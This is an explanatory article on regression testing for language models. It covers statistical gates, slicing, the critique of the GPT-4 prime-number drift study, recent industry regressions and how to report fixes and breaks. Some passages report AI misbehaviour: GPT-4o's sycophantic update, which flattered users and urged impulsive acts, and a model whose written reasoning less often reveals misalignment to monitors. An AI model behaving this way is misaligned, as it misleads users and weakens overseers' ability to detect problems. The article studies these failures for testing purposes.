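A developer who fine-tunes a model has to write their own list of the answers that should stay the same. A *regression suite* is a fixed set of test cases that a team reruns after every change to detect lost behaviour. Programmers have long kept such suites for ordinary software. When a user reports a bug, the programmer fixes it and adds a test that will fail if the bug returns. An ordinary program should give the same output for the same input, so a failed test usually means that the latest change broke something. But *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) cites research on large software projects in which 2–16% of test failures were *flaky*, meaning that the test could pass or fail with no change to the code.

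CheckList, a method that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, brought this style of testing to language models. The tester lists abilities, such as handling negation, and writes cases for each one. Some cases have a known answer. For example, a model that classifies reviews should call "The food was not good" negative. Other cases need no answer key because they compare the model's outputs before and after a change to the text. The tester can change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a person's name, and check that the output stays the same, or add a complaint to a review and check that the model doesn't rate it more positively.

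### What goes into a suite

A team can start its suite with the tasks its users rely on and the failures they have reported. It should rerun each reported failure on the old model before adding it. If a model gets a question right 95% of the time, one user in 20 will see it fail, and the next version will probably seem to have fixed the problem whatever the developer changed.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, add application-specific requirements, which they call *production contracts*. Their example is an assistant that writes code for a company's servers. More than 95% of its database code must pass the tests, every output in JSON (a standard data format) must be valid, and none of the code may fail a security audit. The team groups its test prompts by risk and scores each group separately. If any group misses its threshold, a *gate* blocks the update until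 someone reviews it.

Each case also needs a check that decides whether the output passes.

| Check | Suitable for | Common error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Labels, numbers, multiple choice | Fails a right answer in different words |
| Rule, such as "must be valid JSON" | Formats, required or forbidden text | Passes a well-formed answer with wrong content |
| Unit test, which runs code on known inputs | Programs | Passes code that fails on other inputs |
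| Judge model | Advice, tone, long answers | Changes its verdict at random or favours a style |

What a regression means can depend on what the test checks. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. It found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% (cited by Chishti and colleagues). *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the study, explains that the June version added text around the code and that the test didn't check whether the code itself was correct. The drop matters to a company whose software runs the output without editing it, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4 got worse at programming.

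The team reruns the suite after any change to the model, the prompt, the tools or the settings. If another company hosts the model, the team also needs to run the suite on a schedule, because the host may change the model without notice. Chishti and colleagues recommend recording the model's name and the time of every run.

Chishti and colleagues tried their method on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times through the public website. Login and database code stayed stable across models, but requests for structured data failed more often. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and they suggest that a silent change in the service caused this.

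Ordinary sampling could explain that failure just as well. The website offered no control over the model's settings, and some identical prompts passed in one run and failed in another. Five runs are too few to check a requirement of 100%, because a prompt that passes all five could still have a failure rate as high as 45% (the upper 95% confidence limit). Chishti and colleagues report no pass rates by group and acknowledge that their thresholds were "intuitive".

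A regression gate with a threshold close to a model's usual pass rate will often block a model that hasn't changed. If the true pass rate is 95% and the gate requires more than 95 passes in 100 runs, the unchanged model will fail 56% of the time.

### From single cases to slices

Blocking an update after any failed case is impractical. Suppose a suite has 200 cases and the model passes each one independently 99% of the time. It will pass all 200 in 13% of runs, so the rule would block even an unchanged model 87% of the time. A single failure is also weak evidence that the update made the model worse on that case. If an update lowers the solve rate on a case from 90% to 70%, a failure becomes only three times as likely.

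A suite's total score can hide a serious loss, so Ma and colleagues proposed judging slices of the suite instead. Suppose 40 of the running example's 500 questions are about drug interactions, and the model originally got 36 of them right. If 12 of the 25 breaks and one of the 40 fixes are in this slice, accuracy on this slice falls from 90% to 62.5% while overall accuracy rises by three points. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.003 for the slice, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop.

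That p-value is valid only if the team chose the slice before seeing the results, since anyone who can regroup 500 questions afterward will find some group that got worse. Slices also have to be large enough for at least six answers to flip, because fewer flips can't reach significance.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay adds a third verdict for cases where the evidence is too weak to decide. It tests *agents*, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with the help of tools. The evaluator runs the agent repeatedly on one task, calculates a Wilson interval for its pass rate, and compares the interval with a threshold:

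- If the whole interval is at or above the threshold, the agent passes.
- If the whole interval is below the threshold, the agent fails.
- If the interval includes values on both sides, the result is inconclusive.

Bhardwaj gives an example with a threshold of 85% and an agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs.

| Successful runs | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 78.6% to 95.7% | Inconclusive |
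| 90 of 100 | 82.6% to 94.5% | Inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

The agent needs at least 48 successes in 50 runs to pass, and it fails with 37 or fewer. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would pass only 11% of the time, and nearly all the other results would be inconclusive. Even with 200 runs, it would pass only a little more than half the time.

A suite passes only if every task passes. Suppose it has 20 tasks, each with a true success rate of 97%, well above the threshold. With 50 runs per task, the suite would pass about 1.5% of the time and would otherwise almost always be inconclusive. The team has to decide in advance how to handle an inconclusive result. If it releases the update anyway, the gate will stop only severe failures. If it blocks the update, it will need many more runs or a lower threshold.

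More runs can be expensive. Bhardwaj calculates that testing 50 tasks 100 times each, at $5 to $15 per run, would cost between $25,000 and $75,000 for every change. AgentAssay can reduce this cost with a sequential test, which stops once the evidence is strong enough. If the target success rate is 90% and the test is set to detect a ten-point drop, 20 successes in a row are enough for a pass and five failures in a row are enough for a fail.

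In Bhardwaj's experiments, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs instead of 100. But the agents succeeded in every run, so the experiments showed how many runs the test saved, not whether it could catch a regression. Another method, which compares details such as answer length and the number of steps, had an 86% detection rate for changes in behaviour, which need not be harmful. Bhardwaj's experiments with deliberately introduced regressions are still in preparation.

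AgentAssay also compares an agent's success rates before and after a change. It reports a regression if the drop is statistically significant and at least as large as a chosen threshold, such as ten points. Bhardwaj claims to prove that, with enough runs, this rule has at least a 90% chance of detecting a true drop exactly equal to the threshold. This can't be right, because the measured drop would be below the threshold about half the time, and the rule would then report no regression.

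AgentAssay uses Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of results as independent. That is appropriate for repeated runs of one task, because the old agent's seventh run is unrelated to the new agent's seventh run. When an evaluator combines results from different tasks, however, the test ignores which results came from the same task. Suppose each version attempts the same 100 tasks once, and successes fall from 90 to 82 because of ten breaks and two fixes. Fisher's test uses only the totals and gives a one-sided p-value of 0.08, while the one-sided version of McNemar's test uses the breaks and fixes and gives 0.02.

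### Choosing slices automatically

People usually define slices by topic or risk, but a topic can mix easy cases with hard ones. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, instead group cases by how an agent handled them. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported faults in real software that an agent has to repair. CASPER works in four steps:

1. Run the old agent on all 500 problems and record which repairs pass their tests.
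2. Calculate ten measures from the agent's logs, such as the share of steps it spent testing and how often it edited the same file.
3. Divide the problems into slices at random, then improve the division over thousands of rounds. The search favours slices whose problems had the same result and similar measures.
4. After a change, run the new agent on one to four problems from each slice and rank the slices by how likely they are to have got worse.

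To evaluate the rankings, Muse and colleagues used complete results for both versions after each of four changes.

| Change | Solved before | Solved after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| First prompt change | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second prompt change | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

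Overall scores rose after three of the four changes, but some slices got worse after all four. Noise probably accounts for part of this, because one additional failure makes a slice count as worse. Regression to the mean also inflates the count, because the search tends to select slices where every problem had the same result, and a slice with no failures cannot improve. If an unchanged agent solves each of ten problems 95% of the time, it has a 40% chance of failing at least one in the next run. Muse and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which leaves some noise, and they describe no rerun of the unchanged agent.

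On average, 97–98% of the problems in a CASPER slice had the same result, compared with 74–84% for two standard clustering methods. Only CASPER directly optimised this score, so CASPER's advantage is unsurprising.

The rankings are more relevant to a team with a limited budget. Muse and colleagues scored each ranking by how early the worsened slices appeared in it. With one problem run from each slice, CASPER's score was 8–34% higher than that of a random order. With four, it was 37–46% higher, but by then the team would have run 208 to 240 of the 500 problems. A random order also ignores the results of those runs. Simply ranking the slices by the number of new failures in those runs would have been a stronger baseline, and comparing CASPER with it would have shown whether the measures from the logs add anything.

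### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Grouping the cases doesn't help if a suite leaves out half of them. In the first version of their study, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% in March 2023 to 2.4% in June, a result that Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called "a complete reversal".

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* showed that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. It also tested the same models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. It concluded that both versions were mostly guessing and that only their preferred guess had changed.

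Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own. If the March score on the primes was still 97.6%, the revised results break down as follows.

| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |

A suite of only composites would have shown a 29-point gain from the same update. GPT-4 still got much worse on the balanced set, which appears to contradict the critics.

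But the two sides used different composites. The critics left out any number with a factor below 30, so that the models couldn't find the answer just by looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of those are even or end in 5. A program that called these numbers composite and every other number prime would score about 84% on the balanced test, the same as GPT-4 in March. GPT-4's score is therefore no evidence that it could do more than this, though it doesn't prove that GPT-4 used such a shortcut.

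GPT-4's written working doesn't settle the question either. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers and found the logic mostly sound, with the right conclusion in seven. The critics object that the model listed possible divisors without dividing by them. In one answer, it wrote that 4,323 is not divisible by 3, although 3 × 1,441 = 4,323.

Another task in the revised study gives clearer evidence of what changed. GPT-4 had to count the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. With an instruction to work step by step, accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without the instruction, it rose from 27.0% to 32.0%. The June version mostly ignored the instruction and gave only a final answer, so the update broke a prompt that used to work but did not make GPT-4 worse at answering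 directly.

A better suite for prime numbers would have separate slices for primes, composites with obvious factors and composites without them.

### Other ways a suite can mislead

Saved answers from the old model are useful for finding changes, but someone has to check that each answer is right before a test requires the new model to match it. If a team without an answer key treats every difference as a failure, the old model's mistakes become part of the standard. In the running example, all 40 fixes would count as failures.

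Test cases can also leak into training. Chen and colleagues published all their prompts and the models' responses, which helped the critics examine the result but also lets anyone train a model on those questions. A correct answer from such a model may show only that it has memorised the answer. A similar problem arises without training if a developer keeps rewording a prompt until every case in the suite passes. The team can guard against both by keeping some cases private and using them only before a release. It can also write new cases of the same kind and difficulty. A much lower score on those would suggest that the model or prompt fits the old cases too closely.

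A suite may always pass because its tests are too easy. One way to check is *mutation testing*, which Bhardwaj adapts from ordinary software. The tester deliberately damages the agent, for example by deleting part of its prompt, disabling a tool or substituting a weaker model, and then runs the suite. The *mutation score* is the share of damaged versions that fail. If the suite still passes when the agent can't use its payment tool, it probably has no case that requires a payment. Some changes don't affect the agent's behaviour, so the tester has to exclude them before calculating the score. Excluding too many would inflate the score.

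Bhardwaj also proposes measuring *tool coverage*, the share of an agent's tools that the suite uses at least once. This measure can reveal obvious gaps, but high coverage is only weak evidence that the tools are well tested, because one trivial use of a tool counts as much as a thorough test.

### Regressions that developers' tests missed

Large developers have released regressions even after extensive testing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

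According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a model's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also liked the model, so OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had said it felt slightly off.

The user trial was a poor safeguard because people often like agreeable answers. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, so the trial probably favoured the same behaviour the training had encouraged. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI suspects the combination caused the problem. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when the metrics look good.

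In 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's service made Claude's answers worse. Chishti and colleagues report that one sent up to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong place and another inserted stray characters into the output. Anthropic's public record of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), announced a full technical account on 17 September. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the company explains that its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". If an evaluation checks only the final result, an agent that makes a mistake and corrects it will pass, even if the user had to wait longer or watch it go wrong. Recording errors at each step would detect more of these problems.

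More regressions followed in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, traces complaints about its programming tool to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. Its tests had shown slightly worse results, which it considered acceptable, but users disagreed and it reversed the change in April.
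- On 26 March, it tried to save computation by deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the tool then kept deleting reasoning for the rest of the session, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive.
- On 16 April, it told Claude to keep its messages short. Several weeks of testing had found no regression. A broader set of evaluations later included one with a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

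The bug passed code reviews, unit tests and tests of the complete product. It occurred only after a long pause, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. A suite of short, uninterrupted tasks could have run thousands of times without triggering it.

The 3% drop is weaker evidence than the bug. Anthropic doesn't give the number of questions, and a team that removes instructions one at a time and runs many evaluations will find some drops by chance. But the drop appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

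The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline. Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. It now plans to run a broad suite on each model whenever it changes the tool's instructions, and to release risky changes gradually. During a gradual release, users who still have the old version serve as a comparison group.

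Some regressions have no test because nobody has thought of them. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit partly to training for a "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally rewarded such metaphors. No evaluation score had collapsed, and a single goblin in an answer was harmless. Writing a test in advance would have required someone to anticipate the habit, but comparing word frequencies across successive models could have revealed the trend without an answer key.

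## How to report fixes and breaks together

A team has to report both what an intervention improved and what it broke. The most important figures require no extra testing, because anyone who has graded the original and changed models on the same questions can already count the answers that were fixed, broken, right both times, and wrong both times.

The running example needs some invented details to serve as a full report. Suppose the intervention was steering at medium strength. Before the test, the team declared that answers to the 40 questions about drug interactions, out of 500 in total, should stay the same. It also ran a frozen control, which showed 16 breaks and 16 fixes. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

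| | Steered model | Frozen control |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 325 | 334 |
| Breaks | 25 | 16 |
| Fixes | 40 | 16 |
| Wrong both times | 110 | 134 |
| Break rate | 25/350 = 7.1% (4.9% to 10.3%) | 16/350 = 4.6% (2.8% to 7.3%) |
| Fix rate | 40/150 = 26.7% (20.2% to 34.3%) | 16/150 = 10.7% (6.7% to 16.6%) |
| Net gain in points | 3.0 (−0.2 to 6.2) | 0 (−2.3 to 2.3) |
| Questions that broke in both columns | 3 | 3 |
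| Drug interactions (36 right before) | 12 breaks, 1 fix | 2 breaks, 1 fix |
| Other questions (314 right before) | 13 breaks, 39 fixes | 14 breaks, 15 fixes |

The four counts come first because readers can calculate nearly every other metric from them. The rates include their fractions so that the denominators are clear. The slices show where the damage is. Outside drug interactions, the steered model broke one fewer answer than the control.

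A second table records the choices behind these numbers.

| Entry | Running example | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Exact name and version of each | A different baseline can reverse the result |
| Intervention strength | Medium, chosen on 200 other questions | Weak steering had almost the same net gain and only 4 breaks |
| Answers per question | 1 | A single answer can be right or wrong by luck |
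| Decoding | Temperature 0.7, at most 2,048 tokens; 3 answers cut off before, 4 after | A length limit can turn right answers into wrong ones |
| Grader | Exact match on the option letter, same program for every run | A different grader can create or hide breaks |
| Seeds | One sampling seed per run, no training | A claim about a training method needs results for several seeds |
| Tolerance | Break rate below 5%, overall and on drug interactions; set on 2 November 2026, a week before the test | A team that sets the limit afterwards can always pass |

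Recent *system cards*, in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks, show why some of these entries matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. In an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 but better than Claude Mythos 5, so whether it counts as a regression depends on the baseline.

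Adjusting for answer length reversed a comparison between two models in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). On HealthBench, a test of health advice, GPT-6 Astra scored 56.9 and the older GPT-5.5 scored 58.4. OpenAI also adjusts the scores for length because long answers have more chances to earn points, and after the adjustment Astra led 58.3 to 56.5. OpenAI publishes the raw and adjusted scores along with the average answer lengths, so readers can see the effect of the adjustment. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench results 19 days after publishing the card because it had set up the test wrongly.

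The strength entry should include how the team chose the strength. Yang and colleagues picked one strength per steering method using the same English prompts they used to report its results, and they acknowledge that this may make the methods look better than they are.

### What the numbers allow

The team in the running example could write this conclusion:

> Steering fixed 40 of 150 wrong answers, compared with 16 when the unchanged model was rerun. It broke 25 of 350 right answers, compared with 16 in the rerun, but the evidence that this difference exceeds noise is inconclusive. On drug interactions, it broke 12 of 36 right answers, which is above the 5% tolerance. The evidence that the net gain of 15 right answers exceeds noise is also inconclusive.

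Each comparison uses a McNemar test between the steered model's second run and the control, which is a second run of the unchanged model. Of the 350 questions that were right in the first run, the steered model alone got 22 wrong and the control alone got 13 wrong (p = 0.18). For the difference in fixes, p is at most 0.002, regardless of which questions both runs fixed. For breaks on drug interactions, p is at most 0.013.

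Reporting only that "accuracy improved by three points" would mislead readers. The figure describes one run on these 500 questions, but readers will take it as a claim about the model, and the interval for that claim includes a small loss. A pharmacist who relied on the old model would also learn nothing about the drug-interaction answers.

Reporting "no significant regression" is worse. The team could defend the claim with the p-value of 0.08 for the net change, but that p-value isn't evidence that few answers broke. The claim is also false for drug interactions, where the drop from 36 right answers to 25 is significant.

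OpenAI uses a milder version of this sentence. GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on hateful requests that combine text and images, and OpenAI writes that this regression "is not statistically significant". Reporting the drop is better than leaving it out, but readers also need the number of flips, because a drop based on five or fewer flips can never be significant.

In the control, even the unchanged model exceeded the team's 5% tolerance, with 16 breaks when at most ten were allowed. The team should have run the control before choosing the tolerance. It could then have limited how many more breaks the intervention could have than the control, or asked each question enough times to compare solve rates.

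### Rules for small counts

- **Give counts before percentages.** Steering fixed one of the four wrong answers about drug interactions. Calling this "a fix rate of 25%" makes it sound like a measured ability, although the control also fixed one of four.
- **If either count is below ten, give a ratio only with its interval.** Twelve breaks and one fix make a break-to-fix ratio of 12, but the exact interval runs from 1.8 to 513.
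- **Allow "inconclusive" as a result, and add what would settle the question.** For the net gain in the running example, that would take about 1,130 questions.

The last rule has precedents. Besides declining to certify two of their steered models, Li and Li reported dropping a benchmark before any steering because it failed criteria they had set in advance. One criterion required the model to choose the same action at least 80% of the time when they reworded a request, but it did so only 56% of the time.

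A version of Mythos 5.1 without its safety training scored high enough at running influence campaigns to suggest a dangerous ability. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. More test cases would not fix either problem, so a report should explain why a result is inconclusive.

### Weighting breaks by severity

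A team that considers drug-interaction answers more important than the others can give them a higher weight, *w*. In the running example, the weighted net gain is:

(39 − 13) + *w* × (1 − 12) = 26 − 11*w*

With a weight of 1, the weighted score is the ordinary net gain of 15. It falls to zero at a weight of about 2.4, so the change is a net loss for anyone who thinks a drug-interaction answer matters more than 2.4 times as much as another answer. Publishing this break-even weight is often better than a single weighted score, because readers can apply their own judgment.

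If the team does publish a weighted score, it should report the raw counts for each severity class alongside it and choose the classes and weights before seeing the results. High weights make the score noisier. With a weight of 10, the score is −84, and the 13 flips on drug interactions account for about 96% of its variance.

The same formula would be wrong if the harm from a break differed from the benefit of a fix of equal severity, as it did in Bansal and colleagues' sorting game. In that case, a team needs separate weights for breaks and fixes.

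Severity can also be based on what the model did rather than on the question. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra working on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and labelled misaligned behaviour by severity. On a matched set of tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags at severity 3 or above than GPT-5.6 Sol. A cut-off like this is simple and avoids arbitrary weights, but the decrease is still a net figure. If Sol had 100 flagged tasks and Astra had 47, between 0 and 47 of Astra's could be tasks where Sol had no flag.

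The labels may also miss more of Astra's misbehaviour than Sol's. OpenAI identified misalignment by judging each model's written reasoning, and it found elsewhere in the same card that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to include incriminating information. This could explain some of the decrease, but probably not all of it, because OpenAI's other alignment tests, several of which judged the models' actions, also favoured Astra.

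### Publishing results from private tests

Developers who keep their test questions private can still publish one line per question without its text:

| ID | Slice | Before | After | Control | Reason for failure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0417 | Drug interactions | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong option |
| 2093 | Drug interactions | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Answer cut off |
| 3358 | Other | Wrong | Right | Wrong | – |

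If the model answers each question several times, each result would be a count, such as 7 of 10. A column for the passage or template behind each question would let readers correct for clustering. Question IDs should be random numbers that stay the same across releases, so readers can track each question over time. An ID calculated from the question's text is riskier because anyone who guesses the question can check the guess. The developer can also publish a digital fingerprint computed from the whole test file and a secret random value, so an auditor can later confirm that nobody changed the questions.

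These records can change the conclusion. In the running example, 25 questions broke under steering and 16 broke in the control. Three questions broke in both, and the p-value was 0.18. If all 16 of the control's breaks had also occurred under steering, the totals would be the same, but steering would have nine additional breaks and the control none, and the p-value would be 0.004. A developer who can't publish the records should at least report the number of shared breaks.

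Outsiders can also use per-question results. Kotawala could run paired tests only because the Open LLM Leaderboard had released right-or-wrong results for every question, some of them only to users who requested access.

### What other proposals add and cost

Other researchers have proposed publishing additional figures beside accuracy. These are their costs, and what each figure leaves out.

| Proposal | What it adds | What it leaves out | Cost |
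|---|---|---|---|
| Churn from repeated answers (Cacioli) | Changes in solve rate | How many changes were for the worse | 80,000 answers for two comparisons on 2,000 questions |
| Resolution ratio (Kotawala) | Whether the test is large enough for the net gain | The break rate | None, given results for each question |
| Trade-off curve (Yang and colleagues) | Damage at each strength | Fixes and breaks that cancel within a test | A full evaluation at every strength |
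| Random controls and preset criteria (Li and Li) | Whether the chosen direction matters | Severity | 65 versions of the test per model |

Like the break rate, Cacioli's churn rate, which counts only reliable changes, needs a stated denominator. The 560 questions that changed between two versions of Qwen are 28% of the whole test, but 86% of the questions that remained after Cacioli's exclusions. Reporting improvements and deteriorations separately is more informative than reporting a single churn rate, and takes no more work.

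The resolution ratio is the number of questions in the test divided by the number needed to detect the observed gain reliably. For the running example it is 500/1,130, or 0.44. If the same gain of 15 had come from 15 fixes and no breaks, the ratio would be about 2, and with 90 fixes and 75 breaks it would be 0.17. Kotawala points out that for a single comparison the ratio contains no more information than the p-value. But the ratio is easier to understand, since 0.44 means the test has less than half the questions needed.

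A trade-off curve is worth the extra evaluation when users can adjust the intervention. Yang and colleagues had to limit four resource-intensive benchmarks to 50 of their 500 concepts. A team testing one steering vector at a few strengths would have much less to run, and it could plot fix rates against break rates so that fixes and breaks don't cancel out. In the running example, the three points would be a 12% fix rate with a 1% break rate, 27% with 7%, and 37% with 26%.

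The four counts and the frozen control should come before any of these. Together they require three runs of the test instead of two, which means 1,500 answers in the running example. Collecting ten answers per question in each run would raise the total to 15,000, and is most worthwhile when individual answers matter and the control shows many flips.

### Current practice at OpenAI and Anthropic

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly compared new models with old ones by aggregate scores. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes "improvements in areas like coding, reasoning, and vision". The benchmark table on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives one score for each model on each test,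 without margins of error or counts of fixes and breaks.

Such scores give little information about breaks on a hard test. On FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 32.4%. If these are shares of tasks passed, Fable 5.2 could have failed anywhere from none to all of the tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

Fewer breaks can be hidden when both scores are near 100%. In Anthropic's tests of harmful requests without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time, down from 96.94% for Fable 5. With one answer per request, between 2.3% and 5.3% of the responses must have changed from harmless to harmful. With the system prompt Anthropic uses on its website, the scores were 99.53% and 99.54%, so at most 0.5% of the responses could have changed from harmless to harmful.

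Anthropic's card has some parts of a fuller report, including margins of error for these tests, the areas that got worse and descriptions of typical failures. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs. The card also breaks down the net score on factual questions. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, but its net score was slightly lower. These are changes in totals, so they don't show how many questions Mythos 5 got right and Mythos 5.1 got wrong.

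Reports sometimes claim more than their data support. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time and Mythos 5 54%, each with a margin of 14 points. Anthropic describes performance in this area as comparable overall. If the margins are 95% intervals from independent samples, Fable 5.1 could be anywhere from 14 points worse to 26 points better than Mythos 5 in these conversations, so "inconclusive" would be more accurate.

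OpenAI's safety results are also aggregate rates, and several of its tests are better at finding fixes than breaks. OpenAI built its main set of difficult requests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Its factuality test uses conversations in which users had reported an error by an earlier model, and one of the two scores is how often the new model repeats that error. These tests show whether old problems persist. But the older models gave few good answers on them that a new model could break, so a high score is weak evidence that nothing else broke.

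Readers can't work out the missing counts by comparing one system card with the next. Both companies rescore older models as their tests change, and OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with those in newer ones. Only the developers can match the results question by question. OpenAI already has a matched set for Astra and Sol on its simulated coding tasks, so it could publish all four counts without running either model again.
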